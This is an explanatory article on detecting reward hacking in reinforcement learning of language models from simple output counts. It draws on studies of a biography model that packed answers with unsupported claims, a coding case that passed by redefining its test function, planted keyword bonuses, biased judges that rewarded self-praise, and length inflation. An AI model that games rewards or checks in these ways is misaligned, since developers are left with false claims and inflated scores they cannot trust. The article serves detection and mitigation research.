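# Detecting reward hacking during reinforcement learning from statistics of model outputs

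## What is reward hacking, and what can be measured from a model's outputs while it trains?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, an automatic procedure scores each one, and the training algorithm changes the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is meant to measure what the developers want, but it rarely does so exactly. Reward hacking happens when a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better. It often changes the text in ways that a simple program can count, such as making answers longer or repeating one phrase across many of them. Counting these changes takes less computation than any other way of looking for reward hacking during training, but it is also one of the crudest methods.

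In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to write one-paragraph biographies of famous people. The reward combined scores for detail, correctness and quality, with a small penalty for very simple prose. One language model extracted the checkable claims from each biography, and another compared them with the opening of the person's Wikipedia article. The detail score was the number of claims divided by 15, capped at 1. Correctness was the share of claims that the Wikipedia text supported, and quality was a third model's mark out of ten, rescaled to a maximum of 1. Training went fairly well when the three scores had equal weights, and the researchers then doubled the weight on detail.

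| Average score on held-out names | Before training | Trained with equal weights | Trained with detail doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detail | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Quality | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

Each extra claim, up to the fifteenth, now added 2/15 (about 0.13) to the reward whether or not it was true. The entire fall in correctness cost 0.12. Multiplying the averages gives a rough picture of the result: a biography went from four or five checkable claims, about one of them supported, to at least fourteen, of which one or two had support. (Some of the rest may have been true, since the checking model had orders to reject anything its Wikipedia excerpt did not mention.)

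The reward that training maximised rose from 1.26 to 2.42, and the equal-weighted total, which Wong and colleagues use to measure performance, rose from 0.96 to 1.46. The three scores of the model trained with equal weights add up to only 1.40. But anyone who read a few of the biographies would have noticed that the model had filled them with exact dates, draft positions and award years in parentheses, and with "e.g." lists of invented programmes and doctrines.

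### The training loop

The algorithm behind these runs was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for training on mathematics. The documentation for Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, an open-source implementation, lays out the loop. With the biography settings filled in, one training step goes like this:

1. The trainer draws 16 prompts, each asking for one person's biography.
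2. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, 256 in all. The model in training is the *policy*, seen as a probability distribution over responses, and each sampled response is a *rollout*.
3. The scoring procedure gives every rollout a *proxy reward*, the number that stands in for what the developers want.
4. GRPO compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt and updates the policy.

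The comparison in the last step produces a number called the advantage. For a rollout with reward r_i in a group with rewards r,

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).

Suppose a group has only four biographies, with rewards of 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.6. The mean is 1.3 and the sample standard deviation is 0.2, so the last biography gets an advantage of +1.5 and the others get −0.5 each. The update makes the whole text of the last biography more likely, including any dates in parentheses, and the others less likely. Many versions of GRPO also penalise the policy for drifting from the starting model, though Hugging Face leaves that penalty off by default.

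*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than older methods, because the advantage depends entirely on comparison within the group. The extra samples make it easier to compute statistics on the outputs. A single biography run produced 51,200 biographies in 200 steps, and a script can easily process them all, though that is far more than anyone would read.

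### Where the reward comes from

Proxy rewards for language models come from three main sources, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys how each goes wrong. A *reward model* is a network trained on pairs of answers that people have ranked. It compresses different human preferences into one score, and the policy can exploit whatever reliably won approval in the training data, such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting. An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to score answers, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. Its scores reflect its own biases instead of the annotators', and these can include favoring long answers or answers that praise themselves.

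Automatic checks, such as unit tests for code, are unaffected by style, but they are narrow. A correct final answer earns full reward however the model reached it. In a coding environment that Wong and colleagues built, a program could pass by redefining the function that ran its tests.

### Defining reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the *true objective*: what the developers want, which is usually costly or impossible to measure on every rollout. Researchers had collected examples for years before anyone pinned the idea down (a well-known one is the boat in a racing game that went in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track). Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns. A proxy is hackable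 with respect to the true reward if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In other words, a proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no switch between the robot's eight possible plans raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

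That second case is unusual. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can choose between actions at random, as language models do, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two reward functions is constant. So for practical purposes every proxy is hackable. This is a weak claim, though, because their definition, which they call conservative, requires only that a bad pair of policies exist, and training may never go near those policies. Under a later definition, from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the starting policy.

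The biography run is not a hack by that standard if the true objective is the equal-weighted total, since the total went up. Wong and colleagues still count it as one because the model gained detail by including falsehoods, and they acknowledge that the harm lies in the imbalance between the scores and does not appear in their sum. Their classification seems right, but it rests on a judgement about what a biography is for. Any detector depends on the same kind of judgement, because it can establish that the text has changed, but someone still has to decide whether the change is bad.

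### Why the reward curve is not enough

The obvious thing to watch during training is the reward itself. The trouble is that it rises when the model gets better and also when the model cheats. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write an LLM judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

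Hacking, in these terms, is a period in which the average bias term grows while average true quality stays flat or falls. The developer sees only the left-hand side. To make the parts visible, the researchers built a test environment with a bias of their own choosing. One judge scored each answer normally, and a second added 0.5 whenever the answer showed a particular feature, such as self-praise or certain favoured words. Of eight training settings, six produced hacking. The combined score kept climbing while the ordinary judge's score levelled off or dropped. (The ordinary judge is also a language model, so even here the "true" curve is only a reference.)

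Sometimes a developer can do something similar without special tools. Plotting correctness by itself would have exposed the biography hack immediately, and Hugging Face's trainer logs the average of each reward function separately. This works when the reward has separate parts and the damage shows up in one of them, but not when a judge returns a single score or a unit test reports a pass.

### What can be counted

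An *output statistic* is a number computed from the text of rollouts alone. The common ones fall into five families.

| Family | How to compute it | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Count the tokens (word pieces) in each response; average over the step; track the spread and the share cut off at the limit | Nothing extra, since trainers log it |
| Word and phrase rates | Find the share of responses that match a pattern, or the matches per thousand words | A text search, plus the effort of choosing the words |
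| Formatting | Count bullets, headers, bold labels or parentheses per response | A text search, with care where the task calls for lists |
| Repetition and diversity | Find the share of responses with the same opening words, or divide distinct word sequences by all word sequences | A comparison across responses |
| Code patterns | Measure how much of a response is prose and how much of the code is comments; look for particular function names | A script that separates code from prose |

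Another such statistic is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, a readability score calculated from only the counts of words, sentences and syllables. It often reached 25 or 30 in the hacked biographies, well above any school grade.

Choosing which pattern to count takes more thought than counting it. When Wang, Hao and colleagues rewarded answers for a three-part structure, their counting rule looked for features such as exactly three section headers. It excluded plain lists of three items because ordinary answers often contain them. Repeated wording can be found with less advance knowledge of what to look for. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), nearly every response from the smallest trained model opened with "Unfortunately", usually followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose". The researchers found this by having a language model look through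 batches of responses, but counting first words would also have revealed it. Many of those responses were truthful, so a high count would show that the model had learned a template, but not that it was lying.

In computing time all of this is close to free. A step of the biography run contains at most about 131,000 tokens, which an ordinary processor can search in moments. An LLM judge used as a detector needs a separate call for each of the 256 responses, or 51,200 calls over the run. Even so, most of these numbers go unrecorded by default. Hugging Face's trainer logs the mean, minimum and maximum length and the share of truncated responses, but no word or formatting counts. (It also logs entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's token predictions are. That is useful, but it comes from the model's probabilities and so is not an output statistic.)

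A count means little without a *baseline rate*, the frequency of the feature before training changes it. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025), a practitioner's guide, advises measuring the distribution of output lengths before reinforcement learning starts. The same advice holds for any other feature.

A *monitor* is any detector of suspected hacking, and two other kinds use different evidence. A reasoning monitor is a language model that reads the policy's chain of thought for signs of cheating, so it works only if the policy writes one (Qwen3-4B did not in the biography run). An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the network's internal values as input, so it can flag suspected hacking while the response is still being generated. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) emphasizes this advantage.

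Researchers compared policies with a trusted baseline to catch reward hacking before they used this method on language models. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) treated hacking as an anomaly detection problem in simulations of traffic control and pandemic policy. A detector had to classify a policy as acceptable or not by comparing it with one that people had checked. The baseline detectors measured how much the two policies' choices of action differed. One detector gave a bad policy a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one 89% of the time on a traffic task but 45% of the time on the pandemic task, where guessing would give 50%. Every detector they reported fell below 60% on at least one task. Distance from a trusted policy therefore gives some evidence of hacking, but which distance to use depends on the hack.

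### Onset and lead time

Whether an alarm came early depends on the hack's *onset*, the training step at which the hack begins to spread. The onset in turn depends on the rule used to define it. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. Wang, Hao and colleagues require both a gap between the biased and ordinary scores and a minimum share of high-scoring answers that show the shortcut. They try twelve combinations of thresholds, take the most common result as the onset, and report the full range. The range was steps 91 to 95 for one hack based on favoured words, but 301 to 443 for the three-part-structure hack, so a reasonable change in thresholds can move the onset by 142 steps within the same run.

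The onset of reward hacking also varies between runs that differ only in their random seed. For recipes they had run ten times each, Deng and colleagues used five of the runs to predict the median onset of the other five, with an average error of about 24%. One run in which an alarm came fifty steps before the onset is therefore weak evidence about what will happen in the next.

*Lead time* is the number of steps or checkpoints between an alarm and the point where the damage is plain to human readers. That second point is also hard to determine. For the Wang and Hao paper, five of its six authors labelled 120 responses as showing no shortcut, a weak one or a dominant one, without knowing the training step. They were unanimous on 85, and in all but one of the other 35 they disagreed only between neighbouring labels. So readers can tell a clean answer from a thoroughly hacked one but are less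 sure about the cases in between, where an early warning would be most useful. These readers also had a description of the shortcut, which a developer facing a new hack would not have.

Published figures for lead time, meaning how long a warning sign precedes failure, are imprecise. Von Csefalvay writes that changes in response length often come hundreds of steps before more obvious failures, but the guide gives no training runs to support the number.

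## Why does a reward hack show up in simple counts, and how early?

A simple model of training explains why a reward hack shows up in the text. Training makes every feature that goes along with high reward more common, including features that nobody meant to reward. The model also predicts how fast a hack spreads, and the warning a count can give depends on that speed.

### The covariance relation

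Suppose that training multiplies the probability of each response y by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward r(y), and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one:

π_η(y) = π_0(y) · exp(η · r(y)) / Z(η)

Here π_0 is the starting policy, η measures how much training has happened, and Z(η) does the rescaling. Let f(y) be any feature a program can compute, such as the length of the response, or a 1 if it contains a certain word and a 0 if it doesn't. The derivative of log Z(η) is the average reward, so

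d log π_η(y) / dη = r(y) − E[r]

and therefore

dE[f] / dη = E[f · (r − E[r])] = Cov(f, r).

The average of any feature changes at a rate equal to the feature's covariance with the reward, even if the reward doesn't depend on the feature directly. For example, answers get longer if longer answers happen to score higher.

Now take a keyword that appears in a fraction p of responses. Suppose that it earns a bonus b and otherwise has no connection with how good the response is. Its covariance with the reward is b·p(1−p), so

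dp/dη = b · p(1−p).

The solution is an S-shaped (logistic) curve that rises slowly at first, fastest when half of the responses contain the word, and slowly again near 100%. The log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), are easier to work with because they rise in a straight line with slope b.

In the GRPO example, the four biographies received rewards of 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.6. If only the last one puts dates in parentheses, then p = 0.25 and b = 0.4. The covariance is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.075, so one update with η = 1 should raise the share of biographies with dates in parentheses from 25% to about 32.5%. The exact reweighting gives 33.2%.

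While p is small, growth is close to exponential, so a word that starts ten times as common as another gains ten times as many percentage points per step. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this kind of behaviour "rich-get-richer dynamics".

If responses with the keyword also tend to be better or worse at the task, the log-odds grow at the rate

b + (average task score with the word − average task score without it).

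A feature that hurts the answer therefore spreads more slowly, and it doesn't spread at all if the harm exceeds the bonus.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula reweights every possible response, but GRPO learns only from the responses in the batch. This difference matters most for rare features. In a model whose only adjustable number is the log-odds of producing the keyword, the reweighting formula moves that number at the constant rate b, while ordinary gradient ascent on the average bonus moves it at the rate b·p(1−p). Gradient ascent is slow when the word is rare because few samples contain it. The time a rare word needs to become common grows with log(1/p) under reweighting but roughly with 1/p under gradient ascent, where halving the starting rate roughly doubles the time.

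GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If the task score has standard deviation σ within the group and is unrelated to the keyword, having the keyword is worth about

b / √(σ² + b²·p(1−p))

in advantage. When task scores vary a lot, σ dominates and the bonus counts for little. When they hardly vary, the bonus supplies most of the difference between responses, and its size nearly cancels out. A tiny bonus can then push about as hard as a large one.

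Clipping further slows the change in probabilities in trainers that take several updates on the same batch. It removes the incentive to increase a token's probability once that probability has grown by a set proportion since sampling. Finally, the responses share one set of network weights, so making one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others that resemble it, and some patterns are harder for the network to learn than others.

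Researchers are now trying to measure such pressures in real training runs. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying which training pressures make a trait more common.

### A test with planted keywords

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments that closely resemble the keyword example. Researchers at the company, which runs reinforcement learning for other developers, trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model, for 100 steps with batches of 128 responses. In one set of runs, they asked for a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded the use of a single word, which was different in each run. The table compares their results with a straight line in log-odds.

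| Rewarded word | Baseline rate | Expected number of stories with the word in a batch | Steps to reach 50%, predicted | Steps to reach 50%, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 24 | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 25 | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | 28 | Over 100 |

The predictions use 4.4 steps per unit of log-odds. "Forgotten" started 2.47 units below 50% and took 11 steps to reach it, or 4.5 steps per unit. "Midnight" started 4.14 units below and took 18 steps, or 4.3 per unit. Both rates match the predictions well, but this is weak evidence because the 4.4 figure comes from these two words.

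The rarer words took much longer than the line predicts. "Tuesday" appears in 0.16% of stories, so about four batches in five would contain no example, and the model can't learn about the bonus from those batches. The wait more than doubled between "copper" and "Tuesday" as the baseline rate halved, as expected from gradient ascent on sampled responses. Between "forgotten" and "midnight", however, it grew only 1.6-fold, close to the 1.7 predicted by reweighting and far below the fourfold increase expected from gradient ascent. So the reweighting formula seems to work for words that appear at least a couple of times per batch, while for rarer words the wait seems to depend mainly on how often the word is sampled.

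The lowest baseline rates are very uncertain. The baseline rates all match whole-number counts out of 640 stories: 50 for "forgotten", 10 for "midnight", then 3, 2 and 1. If that is how Prime Intellect measured them, the figure for "Tuesday" comes from one story, and a 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 0.004% to 0.87%. The order of the last three words could easily be wrong. But this uncertainty can't explain the whole delay. Even at 0.004%, the straight line predicts about 45 steps for "Tuesday", and the word's rate had reached only 47.7% after 100 steps.

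Prime Intellect's experiments show that a behaviour can take over even if a developer doesn't see it in several hundred samples. The company concludes that there is no rarity below which a hack is safe. This is too strong if it means that any nonzero starting rate is enough for a hack to take over. A 100-step run samples 12,800 responses, so a hack with a starting rate of one in a million would probably never appear.

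In the mathematical toy model from the post *Physics of RL*, diverse enough training tasks can also make reward-seeking reasoning dominate after training, even if it starts out rarer than other reasoning.

### When the count starts to move

In another group of experiments the researchers rewarded the word "silver" in short responses to more structured prompts. One prompt, about the benefits of exercise, asked for exactly five sentences, no commas, no capital letters and at least two uses of "energy", among other things. The reward was

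(1 − w) · task score + w · (1 if "silver" appears, 0 otherwise),

and the model never received any instruction about "silver".

Prime Intellect divides the hack into three phases. At first, the share of responses containing the word stays near 0%, and the variance of the hidden reward within each group is also near zero. The share then climbs to about 50% over roughly 20 steps, while the variance rises steeply. After that, the share stays above 50%, a point the researchers call liftoff, and the variance falls back towards zero as nearly every response comes to contain the word.

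In every run that hacked, the variance peaked within two steps of liftoff, when between 34% and 58% of responses contained "silver". A peak near 50% is more or less inevitable, because the variance of a yes-or-no feature is p(1−p), where p is the share of responses that contain it, and this is largest at 50%. The timing of the peak supports the idea that learning is fastest near 50%, but the peak is a poor early warning because about half of the responses already contain the hack by then.

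Counting the word itself gives more warning time. Suppose a word starts at 0.47%, like "ocean". A batch of 128 outputs would contain it 0.6 times on average, and five or more times in only about one batch in 2,500, so five appearances would be a clear signal to anyone counting that word. Five appearances is a rate of about 4%, which the word would reach roughly 14 steps before 50% if it rose as fast as the more common words. At that point the rise might be almost invisible on a chart of percentages, though it would already be well under way on a log-odds scale.

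### Why other words change too

The obvious objection is that a developer won't know which word to count. But a hack also moves features that go along with it. If Tuesday is the only rewarded word, the covariance relation says that another word grows at b times its covariance with "Tuesday". Under exact reweighting the total change is simple:

change in the other word's rate = change in Tuesday's rate × (its rate in stories with "Tuesday" − its rate in stories without it).

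Prime Intellect found that rewarding "Tuesday" changed the rates of nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points, "seven" by 12, and "river" and "whisper" by 10 each, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. The researchers attribute these changes to the model moving towards a more specific kind of adventure story, because a weekday doesn't fit a fairy tale.

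If those changes are from the end of the run, when "Tuesday" was in nearly half of the stories, the formula implies that "iron" was about 42 points more common in stories with "Tuesday" than in the rest. This gap may be partly luck, because GRPO reinforces the whole text of a successful response. When only a few early stories contain the rewarded word, GRPO also reinforces whatever else is in them.

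Rewarding "copper" produced almost no spillover, although the word also started out rare. Phrases like "copper key" fit easily into a forest story, so nothing else had to change. A wide set of word counts can therefore reveal an unknown hack, but it works less well when the hack fits naturally into ordinary answers, because such a hack leaves a smaller trace.

### The effect of task difficulty

The researchers also kept the prompt and the hidden bonus the same while changing how they scored the task.

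| How the task was scored | Task score during training | Steps until "silver" reached 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Must pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Must pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The hack spread fastest when the task was impossible or trivial, and slowest when the model could still improve at it. Prime Intellect describes this as a competition between gradients, where the remaining gradient comes from the hidden bonus when the model has nothing more to learn from the task.

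This result makes sense if the trainer used the standard GRPO calculation, which divides by the standard deviation, σ. When every response gets the same task score, σ is near zero and the bonus determines the advantages almost alone. The simple covariance formula doesn't predict the result, because a task score unrelated to the word leaves the covariance unchanged. Some of the gaps between runs are small, though, given how much onset can vary between random seeds. The difference between 38 and 77 steps is more convincing than the order of the three runs in the middle.

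Adding a rule against the letter "v" helped the hack spread, even though the word "silver" breaks that rule. The researchers' explanation is that so many words contain a "v" that the rule put a low ceiling on the task score, and once the score stopped improving, only the hidden bonus was left to learn from.

Telling the model to avoid metals also made the hack appear earlier. When a system message told the 1B model not to write about metals or metallic colours, the hack took off at step 41, compared with step 64 without a message. In a 3B model, it took off at step 53 with the message and step 66 without. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals primes the model to write "silver", even when the sentence forbids them. In terms of the formula, the message may have raised the baseline rate. Measuring that rate before training, under the exact prompt used in training, would test this with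 little compute.

### Slower hacks with an LLM judge

A keyword bonus is unusually easy to detect with simple counts. Wang and colleagues built CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), in which an LLM judge has a known bias, partly to test an agent that looks for hacking in training logs. They trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks, following instructions with the VerInstruct dataset and answering medical questions with HealthBench.

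The onset rule in CHERRL smooths the curves over five steps and requires a gap of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 between the biased and ordinary scores. Since the bonus is 0.5, 16% to 24% of all answers are already earning it at onset. The rule also requires that at least 15% to 30% of answers with nearly perfect combined scores show the feature. An onset in CHERRL therefore comes well into the rise of the S-curve, and a good count could give a warning before it.

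| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical | Polite or reassuring tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Medical | Favoured phrase ("feel free") | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Instructions | Favoured words ("empower") | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
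| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

For comparison, training without the added bias gave benchmark scores of 47.4 on medical questions and 33.3 on instructions. On both tasks, the self-praise hack appeared last and did the most damage. A developer who stopped checking after seeing no hack in the first 300 steps would have missed both.

The odds ratio measures whether the feature tended to occur in successful answers before the hack began. Wang and colleagues count an answer as successful if the ordinary judge scores it above 0.5. Over the first 60 steps, they divide the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers. They find that hacks tend to start later when the ratio is lower, because ordinary learning works against a feature associated with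 failure.

This fits the covariance relation, in which a worse task score reduces the benefit of the bonus. But the effect looks too small to explain the whole delay. If half of the answers without self-praise succeed, an odds ratio of 0.53 means that about 35% of the answers with self-praise succeed. With success scored as 1 and failure as 0, self-praise lowers the average task score by 0.15 and adds a bonus of 0.5, for a net gain of 0.35. The log-odds of self-praise should then grow about 30% more slowly than if it did not lower the task score, which would make the onset 1.4 times as late. The self-praise hacks began four to seven times as late as the tone and favoured-word hacks. They may also have started from much lower baseline rates.

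The paper's follow-up runs weaken the pattern further. The researchers repeated the format hack and the "feel free" hack with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. In both cases the format hack had the higher odds ratio, 0.88 against 0.79 and 0.95 against 0.87, but began much later. Wang and colleagues write that the inverse relationship holds for every bonus size, but it doesn't hold for this pair. The two hacks belong to different tasks, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. The odds ratio still seems useful for spotting a feature that strongly conflicts with the task, but small differences in it mean little.

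The same runs test how the size of the bonus affects speed.

| Bonus | Onset, "feel free" | Steps from 20% to 60%, "feel free" | Onset, three-part format | Steps from 20% to 30%, three-part format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 133 | 29 | 316 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 18 | 301 | 140 |
| 1.0 | 70 | 20 | 262 | 143 |

The simple formula predicts that log-odds grow at a rate proportional to the bonus. For "feel free", raising the bonus from 0.3 to 0.5 should therefore make growth 1.67 times as fast, and the measured increase was 1.61 times. Doubling the 0.5 bonus did not speed up growth any further. Dividing by the standard deviation would produce this levelling off, because a large bonus accounts for most of the variation within a group, so the division partly cancels it.

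With a bonus of 0.5, the format hack needed about 260 steps per unit of log-odds, compared with about 10 for "feel free". Wang and colleagues attribute this to difficulty. When they directly asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded 100% of the time for favoured words, 99% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for the format. A favoured phrase can go at the end of almost any answer, whereas a three-part structure affects the whole response.

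A 66% success rate is weak evidence for such a large difference in speed. Better evidence is that the format hack increased at the same pace whatever the bonus, which suggests that something other than the reward was slowing it. The measurement may also have contributed, because the rule that counted the format ignored plain three-item lists. If the biased judge accepted some of those, the model could have earned the bonus without raising the count.

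A slow climb gives a developer more time but is harder to tell apart from ordinary drift in style. The faster hack leaves little time. If "feel free" had grown by one unit every 10 steps from the beginning, it would have gone from 2% to 20% of answers in about 25 steps.

No hack appeared with the tone bonus on instructions or the format bonus on medical questions, and in both settings the biased and ordinary scores stayed close together throughout. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features were too rare for the model to find in time, though they haven't tested this with longer runs. The planted-keyword results make this plausible, since the keyword "Tuesday" would also have looked harmless in a run of a few dozen steps.

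## What does a change in response length reveal?

Response length was the first output statistic researchers studied closely. From 2020, teams training language models on human preferences repeatedly reported that outputs got longer, and most treated this as a side effect of the training algorithm. The survey by Wang and colleagues now describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking. Changes in length are hard to interpret, though, because answers also get longer when a model learns to solve harder problems, and some hacks make them shorter.

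### How much of the reward came from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in training came from length alone. They trained Llama-7B models against reward models using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. The preference data came from WebGPT (human judgements of long answers to questions), Stack (upvotes on technical answers) and RLCD (conversations with two answers, one deliberately made worse through prompting).

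The researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each band. Suppose there are only two bands, and that short answers earn 0 and long answers earn 1, both before and after training. If the share of long answers goes from 20% to 80%, the average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8, yet an answer of any given length earns no more than before. The whole gain comes from moving to the longer band. In general,

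gain within bands = Σ_b w_b · (average reward in band b after training − average reward in band b before),

where w_b is the share of all answers, from both models, that fall in band b.

| Preference data | Mean length before and after (tokens) | Share of reward gain within bands | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2.0% | 58% | 56% |
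| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53.4% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27.2% | 63% | 64% |

The WebGPT figure is less reliable than it looks because answers more than doubled in length, leaving few length bands with answers from both before and after training. In a second run, a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model held the mean length to 120 tokens, and the share rose to 15.1%, which is still small. Stack is the exception, probably because its answers were already close to the length limit.

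A low share doesn't prove that the gain was fake, since a longer answer can contain more useful information. Singhal and colleagues therefore threw out the reward model and trained on length alone, with the reward

1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target length of 156, 250 or 120 tokens, depending on the dataset. The last two columns of the table give the results, as the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won against its starting model. The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets.

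The language models that judged these comparisons may be biased towards long answers, but that can't fully explain the results. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the WebGPT and RLCD answers were longer than those from length-only training, yet they won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it added description instead. Without the penalty, win rates on the same two datasets fell to 53% and 51%.

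Little of the extra length in the WebGPT runs seems to have been useful, either. Training with length as the only reward produced answers that averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while training with the learned reward increased the average to 230 tokens and the win rate to only 58%.

The strong link between length and reward came from a fairly weak one in the preference data. The longer answer was preferred in only 56% to 63% of pairs, depending on the dataset. But across eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and the reward model's score averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. The reward models learned little from most of the pairs. On the few they scored confidently, they mostly favored the longer answer, even when the shorter one was labeled as better. Balancing the data by length removed the correlation on WebGPT, but it also cut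 the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing.

### Taking length out of the reward model

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tried to separate length from quality inside the reward model. Their model has two outputs, or heads, computed from the same internal features. The sum of the two has to rank the preferred answer in each pair higher. An extra term in the training loss,

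|corr(quality score, length)| − corr(length score, length),

pushes one head to track length and the other to ignore it. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality head.

The quality head's scores had a correlation of −0.03 with length on the test data. Its accuracy was less balanced than that suggests.

| Reward model | Accuracy when the preferred answer is longer | Accuracy when it is shorter |
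| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN, quality head | 82.4% | 45.4% |

When the preferred answer is the shorter one, both models pick it less than half the time. One possible reason is that ODIN removes the correlation between reward and length across a batch of answers to different prompts, which need not remove a preference for the longer of two answers to the same prompt. The policies still improved. Across many training runs, the best ODIN runs scored higher with the judge than the best ordinary runs at nearly all average lengths. Human raters who compared models with answers of similar length also preferred ODIN's. Comparing at equal length follows the same logic as the length bands and is a sensible default for any evaluation with an LLM judge.

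ODIN's correlation term assumes that reward rises linearly with length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a small network to predict reward from length alone, then trained the reward model to be uncorrelated with that prediction. The fitted curve rose steeply for short answers, flattened for longer ones and sometimes dipped slightly at the end. If that shape is common, length will stop growing by itself once answers reach the flat part, so a plateau in response length is not evidence that a hack has gone away.

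A newer approach keeps length in the reward but updates the reward as the policy changes. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, built a reward from eight named features, including length, by training a simple classifier to tell a policy's answers from demonstration answers. When they froze the classifier, average length went from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged only 532. The classifier ended up rating the policy's answers as more like the demonstrations than the demonstrations themselves. The cause was easy to find, because the classifier's weights on length were large and positive. Refitting it during training kept answers near 648 tokens, and the win rate against the original model was 85.8%, compared with 58.1% for the frozen version. (A run that skipped the initial fine-tuning on demonstrations showed no such large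 divergence, so a positive weight on length doesn't always lead to runaway growth.)

### How much growth is necessary

The clearest recent evidence that models can do without most of the extra length comes from Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. Their method, GR3, multiplies each reward by

1 / (1 + α · length / average length in the group).

Two Qwen3 models were trained against a reward model, with ordinary GRPO and with GR3, and tested on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two chat benchmarks that use LLM judges. Of the scores reported, only AlpacaEval's includes a statistical correction for length.

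| Model | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| with GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| with GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| with GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| with GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

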